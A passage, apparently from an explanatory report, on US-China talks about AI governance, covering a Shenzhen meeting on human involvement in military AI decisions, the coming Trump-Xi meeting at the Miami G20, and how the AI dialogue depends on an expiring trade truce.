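| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | People stay involved in military decisions | Bessent's account; no written text | Xi's general call to keep AI under human control |
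| Second dialogue, due 27 November | Nothing known | No announced result | Unknown |

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A broad international agreement on AI there looks unlikely. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the agenda and that people involved saw the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents' meeting. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international frameworks on AI, but he would need American support to get them.

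The two presidents will also have urgent business unrelated to AI. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* notes, and the United States complains that China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths. Bessent and He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, so if the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily stop too.
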